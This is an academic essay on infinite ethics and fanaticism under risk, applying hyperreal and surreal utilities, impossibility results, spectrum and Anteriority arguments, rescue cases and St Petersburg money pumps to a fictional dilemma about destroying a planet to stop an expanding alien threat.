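| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |
| 1, 3, 1, 1, … | 1, 4, 5, 6, … | ω + 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1, 3, 6, 10, … | ω(ω + 1)/2 |

Two sequences stand for the same hyperreal if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and any set that leaves out only finitely many positions counts as large. The sequences therefore have to be running totals. Bostrom points out that if we used the raw values, the sequences 1, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 3, 1, 1, … would stand for the same number, because they differ in only one place. Finite changes would then make no difference, and the paralysis would return.

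Hyperreals obey the familiar rules of arithmetic, so half of ω is less than ω, and ω − ω is zero. They can also be weighted by probabilities to give expected values. In one of Bostrom's examples, one act is certain to produce a world worth ω + 2, while another produces a world worth ω with probability p and otherwise one worth ω + 3. The second act's expected value is ω + 3 − 3p, so it is better if p is less than one third.

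The surreal numbers that Chen and Rubio use allow similar calculations. The mathematician John Conway built them in stages, defining each number by a set of smaller numbers and a set of larger ones. The number is 0 if both sets are empty. If only the set of larger numbers is empty, the number is 1 when the other set contains just 0, and ω when it contains all the whole numbers. Chen and Rubio's coin tosses, which all had the same infinite value in ordinary arithmetic, are worth 0.5ω, 0.5ω + 5,000 and 0.5ω − 5,000 in surreal numbers. A toss with a 90% chance of gaining ω and a 10% chance of losing ω is worth 0.8ω.

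Chen and Rubio also prove that surreal utilities can represent preferences that satisfy modified versions of the usual axioms. The ordinary continuity axiom excludes infinite losses, but their version allows them by letting the balancing probability be infinitely small. However, they start with outcomes whose infinite values are already known. Ord's method is more useful when the infinite loss is the sum of infinitely many finite ones, as when a threat spreads from planet to planet.

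### The sacrifice case with hyperreal losses

Let kω be the loss to everybody else if the threat expands, where k is an ordinary positive number. For an endless row of positions, k is 1 if each position loses one life and fifteen billion if each loses a planet as populous as Huygens.

If we put kω in place of M in the original inequality, the sacrifice is better when

**(p − q)kω > (1 − p)N**.

If the weapon never works, p equals q and the left side is zero, so refraining is better. Killing fifteen billion people for nothing is again wrong by the standard of expected loss. When q is above zero and p is greater than q, the two options no longer tie, because pkω is a larger loss than qkω. The adviser therefore doesn't need an additional rule to prefer the smaller chance.

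Unlike the extended decision rule, the calculation also registers the expansion when the world already contains infinite good and infinite bad. However, the left side is still infinite if p exceeds q by any ordinary positive number, so an attack that lowers the risk from two in a trillion to one in a trillion is worth any finite number of deaths. The value of k makes no difference, so it doesn't matter whether each of the others would lose a life or suffer a pinprick. Ord acknowledges that his approach is fanatical in this sense. He suspects the remedy is to limit how much morality can demand, rather than to change the values.

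N regains some influence only if the difference in probability is infinitely small. Suppose p − q = c/ω, where c is an ordinary positive number. The infinities cancel, and the sacrifice is better when

**ck > (1 − p)N**.

If each position loses one life and p is tiny, c must exceed about fifteen billion. If each position loses a planet like Huygens, c must exceed about 1. We can think of 1/ω as the chance that a fair lottery over the endless row picks one particular planet. The crew should then destroy Huygens only if doing so reduces the risk by more than this chance.

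It is hard to see how the crew could arrive at such a small probability. Chen and Rubio describe a man, whom they consider rational, with a free ticket to salvation that he at first won't sell at any price. After seeing a great deal of evidence that the ticket is fake, he would sell it for some sum but still not give it away, so he must now think the chance that it is genuine is positive but infinitely small. But ordinary evidence can only make a hypothesis less likely by a finite factor. If the chance of an expansion starts at one in a million and becomes a trillion times smaller, it is still one in 10¹⁸, and that fraction of kω is infinite. The crew would have to consider the threat infinitely improbable from the start or receive infinitely strong evidence against it.

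The threshold also depends on how thinly the harm is spread. Ord notes that a stream with a value of 1 only at the square-numbered positions (1, 4, 9, …) totals about √ω, which is infinite but much smaller than ω. A threat that harmed only the planets at those positions would still justify the sacrifice for any ordinary difference in probability. If the difference were c/ω, the expected benefit would be infinitely small and would not justify the sacrifice.

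### When the order of counting decides

The calculation is simple because it assumes that every affected planet loses something. But the Superhappies want to end suffering, so their expansion might help infinitely many miserable planets while altering infinitely many happy ones. Suppose a happy planet is worth 1, a miserable one −1, and an altered or dead one 0.

If happy and miserable planets alternate, the values that the expansion would wipe out are 1, −1, 1, −1, …, with running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so the net loss is at most one planet. The sacrifice prevents an expected loss of at most p − q planets and causes an expected loss of 1 − p, so it cannot be better unless p is above one half. But we could count the same planets in a different order, with two happy ones followed by one miserable one. The running totals then become 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, …, the loss is about ω/3, and even the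 slightest reduction in risk justifies the attack.

Expected values have the same problem. The St Petersburg gamble is worth ω if we add up its contributions toss by toss, but only about log₂ ω if we go through every possible size of prize in turn.

Even with a fixed order, the total can depend on which sets of positions count as large. If the running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the answer is 1 if the set of odd-numbered positions counts as large and 0 if the set of even-numbered positions does. A complete choice of which sets count as large is called a free ultrafilter, and nobody can write one down. Ord prefers to treat a ranking as definite only if every free ultrafilter gives it. The definite rankings are then exactly those of the overtaking criterion, and the hyperreals add numerical values for further calculations.

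Time runs from earlier to later, but space has no natural starting point, so Ord totals the value in space by growing a cube or sphere outwards from an origin and recording the value inside at each stage. Bostrom gives the example of an endless line of locations worth …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. If we start at the location worth −1 and expand equally in both directions, the total is −2ω + 1. If we start at the location worth 1, it is 2ω − 1. Two people at these locations, each counting from their own, would therefore disagree about whether this world is infinitely bad or infinitely good. Bostrom suggests centring the count on whoever is making the decision, which seems a poor basis for an impartial ethics. Ord accepts that physics provides no privileged origin and that relativity makes the problem worse, so he thinks the method needs substantial development before it can apply to a realistic universe.

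If the expansion would do roughly the same harm everywhere, the loss is infinite from every origin, so the comparison still favors sacrificing the people of Huygens. The choice of origin matters when harms and benefits are mixed, or when the harm is concentrated in some directions.

### Limits on every ranking

Someone might hope for a better rule that avoids these difficulties. Several impossibility results show that no rule can have every feature we would want. They involve three conditions:

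- **Pareto:** if one world is better for some locations and worse for none, it is better overall.
- **Finite anonymity:** rearranging the values of finitely many locations makes no difference.
- **Unrestricted anonymity:** rearranging any number of values, even infinitely many, makes no difference.

Pareto and unrestricted anonymity contradict each other. In an example from *On infinite ethics*, the same people have lives worth 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, … in one world and 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … in another. The second world is better for infinitely many people and worse for none. But each world has infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can rearrange one into the other, which makes them equally good under anonymity. The conflict remains even if Pareto applies only when everybody gains. Suppose there is one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If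 each person gains 1, everybody is better off, but there is still exactly one person at each level.

Most philosophers who work on this give up unrestricted anonymity. Wilkinson argues that doing so need not be unfair. Impartiality requires indifference between benefiting one group and benefiting another of the same size, but the size of an infinite group can be defined in more than one way. Two infinite groups are the same size under one definition if their members can be paired off, but under another, the group that occurs more densely along a line is larger.

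Pareto and finite anonymity are compatible, but Zame (2007) and Lauwers (2010) showed that a ranking satisfying both must either leave some pairs of worlds unranked or rely on the axiom of choice. That axiom asserts that infinitely many selections exist without giving a rule for making them. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, object that a ranking that relies on it would contain infinitely many brute facts about which worlds are better. They take this as a fairly strong argument that some outcomes cannot be compared.

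Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, study whether each world's value can be an ordinary real number if we require less than full Pareto. They prove that a suitable function exists only if the possible welfare levels contain no subset ordered like the positive and negative whole numbers. Levels of 0, 1, 2, 3, … meet this condition, but a continuous scale from 0 to 1 does not. Because the function they construct is unaffected by any rearrangement, it must violate full Pareto in cases like the one above, where some people gain and others stay the same. It therefore fits the sacrifice case poorly, since the complaint about paralysis was that the deaths of N people should always count.

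These results constrain theories that try to rank all outcomes, but they don't show that the crew's two options can't be ranked. If every affected planet would be worse off under one option, even modest principles are enough to compare the two.

### Acting on a finite part of an infinite world

Tarsney and Wilkinson rely on principles of this kind. To compare two outcomes, they subtract the value at each location in one from the value at the same location in the other, then add up the differences. If the outcomes differ at only finitely many locations, the sum is finite, because every other location adds zero. For choices under risk, they multiply each value a location might have by how much more probable that value is under the first option than under the second, then add the results over all values and locations. The first option is better if the sum is positive whatever the order of adding.

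They conclude that when our choices change the probabilities for only finitely many locations, we can reason as if only those locations existed. This also resolves much of the worry about random effects. Rita's choice may alter who lives a billion years from now, but she has no reason to think it makes any particular distant event more or less likely, so those events don't affect the comparison.

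At Huygens the result depends on how far the aliens could spread. If they could reach only a finite number of people, M, the infinitely many others elsewhere are irrelevant and the original finite test applies. If the expansion would kill people on infinitely many planets, the sacrifice raises each planet's chance of survival by p − q and lowers that of Huygens by 1 − p. These changes sum to infinity in favour of the sacrifice, whatever order we add them in. So Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle supports the adviser without any hyperreals, ultrafilters or privileged origin.

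Tarsney and Wilkinson think most of our choices have predictable effects on only finitely many locations, or very nearly so. But they do not rule out physical possibilities in which humanity's survival would affect infinitely many lives, and they accept that any theory in the spirit of theirs should give such effects priority over any finite effect.

The principle still gives no ranking if the expansion would harm infinitely many people and relieve infinitely many others, because the sum then depends on the order in which the effects are added. Tarsney and Wilkinson think that the options in such cases may be incomparable. The adviser could not then claim that destroying Huygens is better, and the president could not use total value to claim that it is worse. If too many real choices were like this, Tarsney and Wilkinson would consider it a good reason to abandon the risk-neutral adding up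 of value altogether, though they still find that approach more plausible than the alternatives.

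## Arguments that a remote finite loss can outweigh a certain one

The adviser at Huygens can offer two arguments for negative fanaticism even to someone who refuses to consider infinite losses or sees no reason to multiply harms by their probabilities. To keep the arguments simple, suppose that the sacrifice is certain to work, so the choice is between N certain deaths and a probability p of a much larger finite loss.

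### The spectrum argument

One argument moves from a certain loss to an extremely improbable one through many small steps, each of which seems to make things worse. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with gains. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers her ten years with probability 0.999 instead, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks excellent. She makes 50,000 of them and dies that night, having been left with less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

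With losses, the sequence begins with fifteen billion certain deaths at Huygens. Each step multiplies the deaths by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Step | Probability | Deaths if the disaster happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1 | 0.999 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 2 | 0.998 | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰¹⁰ |
| 10,000 | 0.000045 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰⁰¹⁰ |
| 50,000 | less than 10⁻²¹ | 1.5 × 10⁵⁰⁰¹⁰ |

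The argument has two premises:

1. If a disaster becomes slightly less probable but vastly larger, the prospect is worse than before.
2. "Worse than" is transitive, so if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

The first premise implies that each prospect in the sequence is worse than the one before it, and the second implies that the last is worse than the first. Anyone who accepts both must prefer losing Huygens for certain to running a risk of less than one in 10²¹ of the final disaster. The sequence can be extended indefinitely, so for any positive probability, some finite death toll outweighs the certain loss. The probability falls below one in a million after 13,809 steps and below one in a googol after about 230,000.

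The premise says only that some increase in deaths would be large enough to make up for the lower probability, and the tenfold increase is an illustration. Suppose someone's utility falls with the logarithm of the number of deaths, so that each tenfold increase adds the same disutility. After about 990 steps, a tenfold increase is no longer enough for her, but some larger increase always is. At the final probability in the table, the death toll would need about 5 × 10²² digits to outweigh the loss of Huygens.

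The argument depends on losses being unbounded. After seventy steps the deaths outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, while the probability is still above 90 per cent. Someone who thinks populations have a maximum size could use smaller increases. If the deaths rise by only 0.2 per cent at each step, the probability reaches one in a million at about 1.4 × 10²² deaths, which is less absurd. But anyone who always thinks 0.2 per cent more deaths outweighs a 0.1 per cent lower probability is already close to risk-neutral, so this version is unlikely to persuade somebody who rejects expected value.

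### Denying a premise

If the crew deny that "worse than" is transitive, they can accept every step and still think that the certain loss is worse than the final gamble. But then every prospect in the sequence is worse than some other. Starting with the final gamble, they would pay a little to move back one step, then another, until they reached the certain loss. They would then pay once more to exchange it for the final gamble, and end up where they began, but with less money. Tarsney, who mostly takes transitivity for granted, notes that arguments about sequences of choices support it. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give it up.

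Anyone who denies the first premise must hold that at some point no increase in the number of deaths can make up for a 0.1 per cent drop in probability. They might then agree to make a catastrophe a googol times larger to cut its probability from 37 to 36.96 per cent. Bounded utility has this result once a catastrophe counts for 99.9 per cent of the worst possible loss, because no larger catastrophe can then be bad enough to make up for the lower probability.

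Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about losses. They doubt that additional years of bad life become less bad as they accumulate, and additional deaths don't seem to become less bad either. It would be strange to tell the people of one planet that their deaths hardly matter because the people of so many other planets would die too. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* raises a related objection, that anyone who avoids fanaticism risks being "absurdly sensitive" to small differences in probability.

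Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, agrees that this argument is powerful but rejects fanaticism. He argues that some of the arguments for fanaticism are a problem only for the less plausible moderate views, while others are a problem for fanatics too. Tarsney also thinks an opponent can deny the first premise. He thinks the argument mainly weakens the presumption against fanaticism, since the alternatives are strange too. That seems fair. Most of us feel sure about the first few steps, but hardly anyone has a firm intuition about whether a 0.1 per cent change matters when the probability is already one in 10²⁰. An opponent whose theory rejects a step only at that point gives up less than one whose theory rejects a step at 37 per cent.

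### The argument from Anteriority

Tarsney finds another argument more compelling, though ultimately unconvincing. It starts from the idea that a prospect's value depends on what it offers to individuals. A precise version of this idea is the principle of *Anteriority*, which holds that two prospects are equally good if they give each possible individual the same chance of existing and of having a life of any given quality.

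The argument also relies on transitivity and two other principles. Under *Superdominance*, one prospect is worse than another if each of its possible outcomes is worse than every possible outcome of the other. Under *Negative Additions*, adding enough people whose lives are miserable enough can make any good outcome worse than any given bad one.

Suppose p is one in four. By Negative Additions, there is some number n of miserable people whose addition to the outcome in which everybody lives would make it worse than the loss of Huygens. Take four separate groups of n possible people, A, B, C and D, and four equally likely states of the world. The table lists the miserable people who exist in each state in addition to everybody already alive.

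| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | A | B | C | D |
| Concentrated | A, B, C and D | nobody | nobody | nobody |

The proof then has three steps:

1. In every state, Spread adds n miserable people, which is worse than losing Huygens. By Superdominance, Spread is worse than the certain loss of Huygens.
2. Under both prospects, each person in the four groups has a one-in-four chance of a miserable life and otherwise never exists. Everybody else's life is the same. By Anteriority, the two prospects are equally good.
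3. By transitivity, Concentrated is also worse than the certain loss of Huygens. But Concentrated is just a one-in-four chance that 4n miserable people come into existence, with everybody living happily otherwise.

The same reasoning works for a probability of one in a million if there are a million groups and a million states, and smaller probabilities require only more groups. Some philosophers reject Negative Additions because they think we can never compare populations of different sizes. But it holds on many views, including some on which each additional life matters less than the last.

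If the people at risk in a sacrifice case already exist, the argument does not need Negative Additions. Suppose there are four inhabited planets, each with slightly more people than Huygens. Losing one of the four for certain is worse than losing Huygens. Anteriority then implies that a one-in-four chance of losing all four is also worse than losing Huygens for certain. Comparing expected deaths gives the same verdict, but this argument does not require multiplying deaths by their probability. Someone who counts the square root of the number of deaths would accept the one-in-four risk unless it threatened more than sixteen times the population of Huygens, so she has to reject Anteriority.

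### A contradiction with infinitely many outcomes

Goodsell (2020) proved in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* that Anteriority conflicts with other basic principles when a prospect can have infinitely many outcomes. Tarsney gives a version that uses Superdominance, Negative Additions and a matching principle about adding happy people.

Suppose that a happy life adds 1 to the value of the world and a miserable life subtracts 1. A prospect called Up has infinitely many possible states, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The table shows what each group of people contributes in the first four states. A dash means that the group does not exist in that state.

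| Group | State 1 (1/2) | State 2 (1/4) | State 3 (1/8) | State 4 (1/16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 people | – | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 people | – | – | +4 | −4 |
| 8 people | – | – | – | +8 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Each new group is just large enough to outweigh the misery of all the earlier ones, so Up is certain to make the world better by 1. If we swap happiness and misery throughout, we get another prospect, Down, which is certain to make the world worse by 1. By Superdominance, Up is better than Down.

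Each person's chances are the same under Up and Down. The first person has a 1/2 chance of being happy and a 1/2 chance of being miserable, because 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on add up to 1/2. Each member of the second group has a 1/4 chance of happiness, a 1/4 chance of misery and a 1/2 chance of never existing. Members of every later group also have the same chances under both prospects. By Anteriority, Up and Down are therefore equally good, which contradicts the previous result. No outcome contains infinitely many people or infinite value.

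A defender of fanaticism can restrict Anteriority to prospects with finitely many outcomes. This restricted version is sufficient for the argument about Huygens, and many rules that hold for finite collections fail for infinite ones. Restricting the number of people is not enough, as Goodsell shows with an example involving only Ann and Bob, who are both certain to exist. In the first prospect, Ann and Bob always have equal welfare, which is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. In the second, a fair coin decides which of them has 2, and the other has 4 with probability 1/2, 8 with probability 1/4, 16 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each person's chances are the same in both prospects, but the possible totals are 6, 10, 18 and so on instead of 4, 8, 16 and so on, so the second prospect is better if totals matter.

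The other response is to give up one of the principles entirely. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds the same pattern in two related arguments that appeal to distant events our choices cannot affect. He asks what could justify a restricted principle without also justifying the unrestricted one. The reason for believing Anteriority was that nothing matters except what each individual stands to gain or lose, which applies regardless of the number of outcomes. If this reason leads to a contradiction in one case, we should trust it less in the others. That doesn't refute the finite principle, and Russell leaves the truth of fanaticism open.

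Tarsney keeps Superdominance and rejects Anteriority. Anteriority depends on facts about which person in one possible world is the same individual as someone in another, and he doubts that there are any deep facts of this kind. He calls his reasons idiosyncratic. They are more persuasive for people who might never be born than for the victims in a sacrifice case, since the president of Huygens would surely have been the same person if the ship had never fired.

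### The Great Escape

Tarsney also gives a finite counterexample, the *Great Escape*. A black hole will make the Earth uninhabitable in fifty years. Humanity can build one starship to carry a few people to another star, and must choose between two designs. Design 1 works only if a physical theory, Theory 1, is true, and Design 2 works only if its rival, Theory 2, is true. Scientists think the theories are equally likely. If Theory 1 is true, the universe is so large that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations. If Theory 2 is true, humanity is very probably alone.

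| | Theory 1 (many civilisations) | Theory 2 (humanity alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | Humanity survives, as do the others | No intelligent life remains |
| Design 2 | Humanity dies out, but the others survive | Humanity survives |

Each individual's chances are the same under both designs, so Anteriority implies that they are equally good. Tarsney thinks we could reasonably prefer Design 2, because intelligent life then survives somewhere whichever theory is true. He would even permit a small extra tax on everybody to pay for it. If he is right, a prospect's value can depend on how different people's fates are correlated, which contradicts Anteriority.

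The example gives good grounds for doubting Anteriority, but it is a weaker argument for sparing Huygens than it may seem. Someone who wants to avoid an empty universe dislikes a risk that everybody will die together. In the example with four planets, she might think a one-in-four chance of losing all of them is worse than the certain loss of one. She already thinks the certain loss of one of those planets is worse than losing Huygens, so she would then have more reason to destroy Huygens.

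To resist the argument, one has to prefer the concentrated risk, as someone might if she wanted above all to maximise the chance that no planet dies. Tarsney also describes people with a similar aim, who want to minimise the probability of a catastrophe. Which option they should prefer depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If losing one planet is enough, the concentrated risk is better because it leaves a three-in-four chance of avoiding any catastrophe. If only the end of intelligent life counts, spreading the harm is better. Rejecting Anteriority therefore permits refusing the sacrifice but gives no particular reason to refuse it.

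### Kowalczyk's rescue argument

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk defends a narrower conclusion, which applies only to rescues. A volcano threatens two islands, with one person on the small island and four on the large one. You have the only boat. You would certainly reach the small island, but you would have a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one.

Suppose first that, as far as you know, each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If you go there, each person has a 1/5 chance of surviving, or 3/15. If you try for the large island, each has a 4/5 chance of being there and you have a 1/3 chance of arriving, which gives 4/15. Everybody has a better chance if you try for the large island, so that seems the better choice.

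Now suppose you do know who is where. Each course still saves as many people as it did before, whatever the sea does. If saving some people is as good as saving the same number of others, learning who is where should not change which course is better. So trying for the large island is still better, even though the person on the small island now has no chance of surviving.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. With n people on the small island, m on the large one, and a probability p of saving the large island if we try, trying is better whenever pm is greater than n. However small p is, a large enough m satisfies this.

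Kowalczyk shows that the argument assumes little. It is compatible with letting individuals ignore tiny probabilities in their own lives, because each person only compares a smaller chance of survival with a larger one. It also fits at least one view that gives absolute priority to the worst-off and never lets many small benefits outweigh a large loss to one of them. It does conflict with ignoring small probabilities when judging what is best overall. If a decision-maker can give only a range for p, the range must stay above some positive number, so the argument yields no verdict for a crew whose estimates for the aliens' arrival reach down to zero.

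These premises also contradict one another when infinitely many people might need rescuing. Kowalczyk describes an endless row of people and two ways of helping them. Both save one person with probability 1/3, two with probability 2/9, four with probability 4/27, and so on. One always starts with the first person in the row, while the other saves only the second person, or only the third and fourth, or only the next four, and so on. Starting with the first person gives everyone a better chance of being saved, even though both ways save the same numbers with the same probabilities.

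Kowalczyk replies that "better than" may have no single correct meaning in infinite cases, just as the size of an infinite group can be defined in more than one way. The competing definitions of size all agree about finite groups. If every acceptable extension of "better than" to infinite cases also leaves the finite rankings unchanged, fanaticism about rescues still holds. But an opponent can deny that every acceptable extension does so. A theory with bounded utility ranks infinite cases consistently by departing from Kowalczyk's principles in some finite ones, and he would need a further reason to exclude it.

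### When the rescue requires killing

The captain lets the person on the small island die, whereas the crew at Huygens kills people who would probably have lived. As far as the value of the two options goes, this makes little difference. Imagine that everybody on Huygens and the other threatened planets is equally likely to be living on any of them. If the crew refrains, each person dies with probability p. If the crew attacks, each person's risk of death is

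**(N + qM) / (N + M)**.

Attacking gives everybody a better chance of survival exactly when it lowers expected deaths. For example, if p is one in a million, q is zero and M is ten million times N, the attack cuts each person's risk from one in a million to about one in ten million. Kowalczyk then extends this ranking to the real case, where everybody knows who lives where.

But he limits his conclusion to what is best and does not claim that it settles what anyone ought to do, partly because a version about obligation would need a more controversial form of transitivity. The step from unknown to known victims is also harder to defend when someone has to kill them. Before people know where they live, each faces a one-in-a-million risk of death, and they might all agree to the attack. Once they know, the people of Huygens face certain death and have no reason to agree.

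Some philosophers think this difference in knowledge matters morally. *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights* (2020) argues that ignorance of who will die affects the ethics of killing. On such a view, the crew might be allowed to approve an attack on some unknown planet but not on Huygens.

That combination is hard to maintain over time, as Kowalczyk argues in *People in Suitcases* (2023). *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* describes one difficulty. Three people are inside suitcases, two on a railway track and one on a footbridge above. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would kill the person inside but stop a train from killing the other two. Nobody knows who is where, so pushing reduces each person's risk of death from two in three to one in three. Suppose pushing takes an hour, and after half an hour you will see who is inside. Someone who permits killing only when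 it improves everybody's chances would start pushing and then stop, leaving the person on the bridge traumatised and saving nobody. Refusing to push at all avoids this, but means rejecting something that all three would want.

The blog Practical Ethics takes the opposite course in a case where doctors could kill one patient to save five. Its author would choose a policy of killing the one if he didn't know which patient he was, and concludes on consequentialist and contractualist grounds that killing one innocent person to save five is always permissible. This goes well beyond Kowalczyk's rescue argument. A person on Huygens can accept that she would have agreed to the attack before knowing where she lived, and still deny that this permits the crew to kill her now.

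## Paradoxes that follow from stakes without a limit

Anteriority and Kowalczyk's principles about rescues both led to contradictions once a prospect could have infinitely many outcomes. A fanatic could give up those principles and still accept fanaticism, perhaps because she trusts expected value. But such prospects also cause trouble for fanaticism, whatever her reasons for accepting it.

### A St Petersburg gamble in deaths

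We can scale up the earlier St Petersburg gamble to the population of Huygens, so that an expanding threat kills 2ⁿ × N people with probability 1/2ⁿ, where n is any whole number from 1 upwards. With N = 15 billion, some of the possibilities are:

| n | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 30 billion | 15 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 60 billion | 15 billion |
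| 3 | 1 in 8 | 120 billion | 15 billion |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 15 trillion | 15 billion |
| 40 | about 1 in a trillion | about 1.6 × 10²² | 15 billion |

As before, every possible death toll is finite but the expected number of deaths is infinite. The prospect therefore ranks as worse than any outcome it can produce, and the crew would have to regard any actual death toll as good news. By this measure, losing 1,024 planets like Huygens for certain is better than facing the expansion, even though the expansion has a 99.8 per cent chance of killing fewer people than that.

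As with a single infinite loss, expected deaths do not distinguish a bad threat of this kind from a worse one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a variant called the Moscow game, in which the coin is slightly more likely to produce a long run. A threat that followed the Moscow game would be more dangerous than one that followed the St. Petersburg game, but both would have an infinite expected death toll.

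Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the original problem, about a game with money prizes, in 1713. In 1738 his cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered that an extra coin matters less to someone who already has many, so the game has only a finite expected utility. The economist Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back, unless utility has an upper limit.

The same thing happens with deaths. If the badness of a catastrophe is the square root of the number of deaths, the expansion in the table is only as bad as the certain death of about 5.8N people. But if the expansion kills 4ⁿ × N people instead of 2ⁿ × N, the badness doubles at each step and the expected badness is infinite again.

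A limit on the number of possible victims also makes the expected death toll finite. If at most 10⁵⁰ people could ever die, the expected death toll of the expansion in the table is about 133N, or two trillion people. It is this small because each doubling of the limit adds only N. But the crew would have to be certain of the limit. If they gave even a tiny probability to the death tolls continuing without limit as in the table, the expected death toll would be infinite again.

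### The same paradox without expected utility

Someone might blame all this on the habit of multiplying values by probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism produces the same paradox without any multiplying. Their argument concerns gains, but it works for losses too:

1. Take any loss, L₀. By negative fanaticism, there is a loss L₁ so bad that a 1/2 chance of it is worse than L₀ for certain.
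2. There is also a loss L₂ such that a 1/4 chance of it is worse than L₁ for certain, and so on. In general, a 1/2ⁿ chance of Lₙ is worse than the previous loss for certain.
3. Now consider a gamble that brings L₁ with probability 1/2, L₂ with probability 1/4, L₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. For any n, this gamble is at least as bad as a 1/2ⁿ chance of Lₙ and no loss otherwise, which is worse than the previous loss for certain.

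By transitivity, the gamble is worse than every loss it could lead to. Someone who counts all deaths equally could construct such a gamble with death tolls a little above 2N, 8N, 64N, 1,024N and so on.

The third step relies on what Beckstead and Thomas call outcome-outcome dominance, the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it would turn out at least as well no matter what happens. The result conflicts with prospect-outcome dominance. For losses, this principle holds that one prospect is worse than another if it is worse than every outcome the other could have. The gamble is worse than each of its own outcomes, so the principle implies that it is worse than itself. A fanatic must therefore reject transitivity or one of the two dominance principles. Beckstead and Thomas find both principles compelling and count the conflict as a serious objection to fanaticism.

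Tarsney reaches the same paradox through stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Preferring the dominant prospect is one of the least controversial principles in decision theory, because that prospect is better by any standard of success one might choose.

Suppose the crew must face one of two independent gambles of this kind, threat A or threat B, each with its own coin. Whatever death toll either threat turns out to have, the crew would rather suffer it than face the other threat, whose toll is still unknown.

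Russell and Isaacs use this pattern to show that their risk-neutral character, Lin, violates what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if one option is better than another given each possible answer to some question, it should be better overall, even if there are infinitely many answers. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the version for finitely many answers, which is central to orthodox decision theory.

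### A money pump for fanatics

Tarsney turns these preferences into a money pump, a series of choices in which someone follows her preferences and ends up worse off than she needed to be. His example uses an endless list of prizes, each so much better than the one before that a fanatic prefers a 1/2ⁿ chance of prize n to prize n − 1 for certain. Someone tosses a blue coin and a green coin, each until it lands tails. The table shows which prize each prospect gives.

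| First tails on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green (green coin) | prize 1 | prize 2 | prize 3 | prize 4 | … |
| Blue (blue coin) | prize 2 | prize 3 | prize 4 | prize 5 | … |
| Blue Plus (blue coin) | prize 3 | prize 4 | prize 5 | prize 6 | … |

The fanatic first chooses between Blue and Blue Plus. If she chooses Blue Plus, she sees how the blue coin landed and can then exchange her prize for Green.

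She knows she will make the exchange, because she prefers Green to any particular prize, so choosing Blue Plus means ending up with Green. Blue is better than Green, since it offers higher prizes with the same probabilities, so she chooses Blue. But if she had chosen Blue Plus and kept it, she would have won a better prize however the coin landed.

A parallel argument works for losses. Suppose the crew faces a threat that will bring loss 1, 2, 3 or a worse one, depending on the green coin. They can settle at once by accepting a loss one step worse than the green coin shows. If they wait, they will see the blue coin and can then swap the threat for a certain loss two steps worse than the blue coin shows. They know they would swap, because they consider the threat worse than any certain loss on the list. Settling at once is better than waiting and swapping, so they settle. They always lose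 one step more than if they had waited and refused the swap.

One reply is that a fanatic should make a plan at the start and keep to it, even if she later prefers something else. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and it would let her choose Blue Plus and keep the prize. Tarsney doubts that a past decision gives her this kind of reason to act against what she now prefers. Sticking to a plan makes sense when the temptation to abandon it is weakness of will, but here the later preference is just as rational as the earlier one. Russell and Isaacs think resolute choice amounts to giving up, since decision theory would then guide only the choice of a plan.

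Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that in infinite cases, a sure loss does not show that a person is irrational. On their view, if each choice is rational when she makes it, she has made no mistake by the standards of decision theory. She loses because she cannot control her later choices, and she would avoid the loss if she could bind herself to a plan in advance.

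Russell and Isaacs object that this reasoning has nothing to do with infinity and would equally excuse people whose finite choices lead to sure losses. Many decision theorists treat such losses as evidence of irrational preferences. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) also argues that disaster should count against a decision rule even if it strikes only people who cannot bind themselves to later choices. Tarsney nevertheless thinks the fanatic's best option is to accept that rational people sometimes make choices like this. He would consider accepting it himself if the arguments for fanaticism convinced him, but he counts the money pump as significant evidence against fanaticism.

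A fanatic could also refuse to consider prospects with infinitely many outcomes. Arntzenius and colleagues call restrictions of this sort a "craven line of retreat". The restriction is especially awkward in a sacrifice case. If a worse death toll is always possible, someone who doesn't know how far a threat will spread can reasonably give some probability to every toll. Her probabilities might fall fast enough to keep the expected number of deaths finite, but fanaticism doesn't guarantee that they will.

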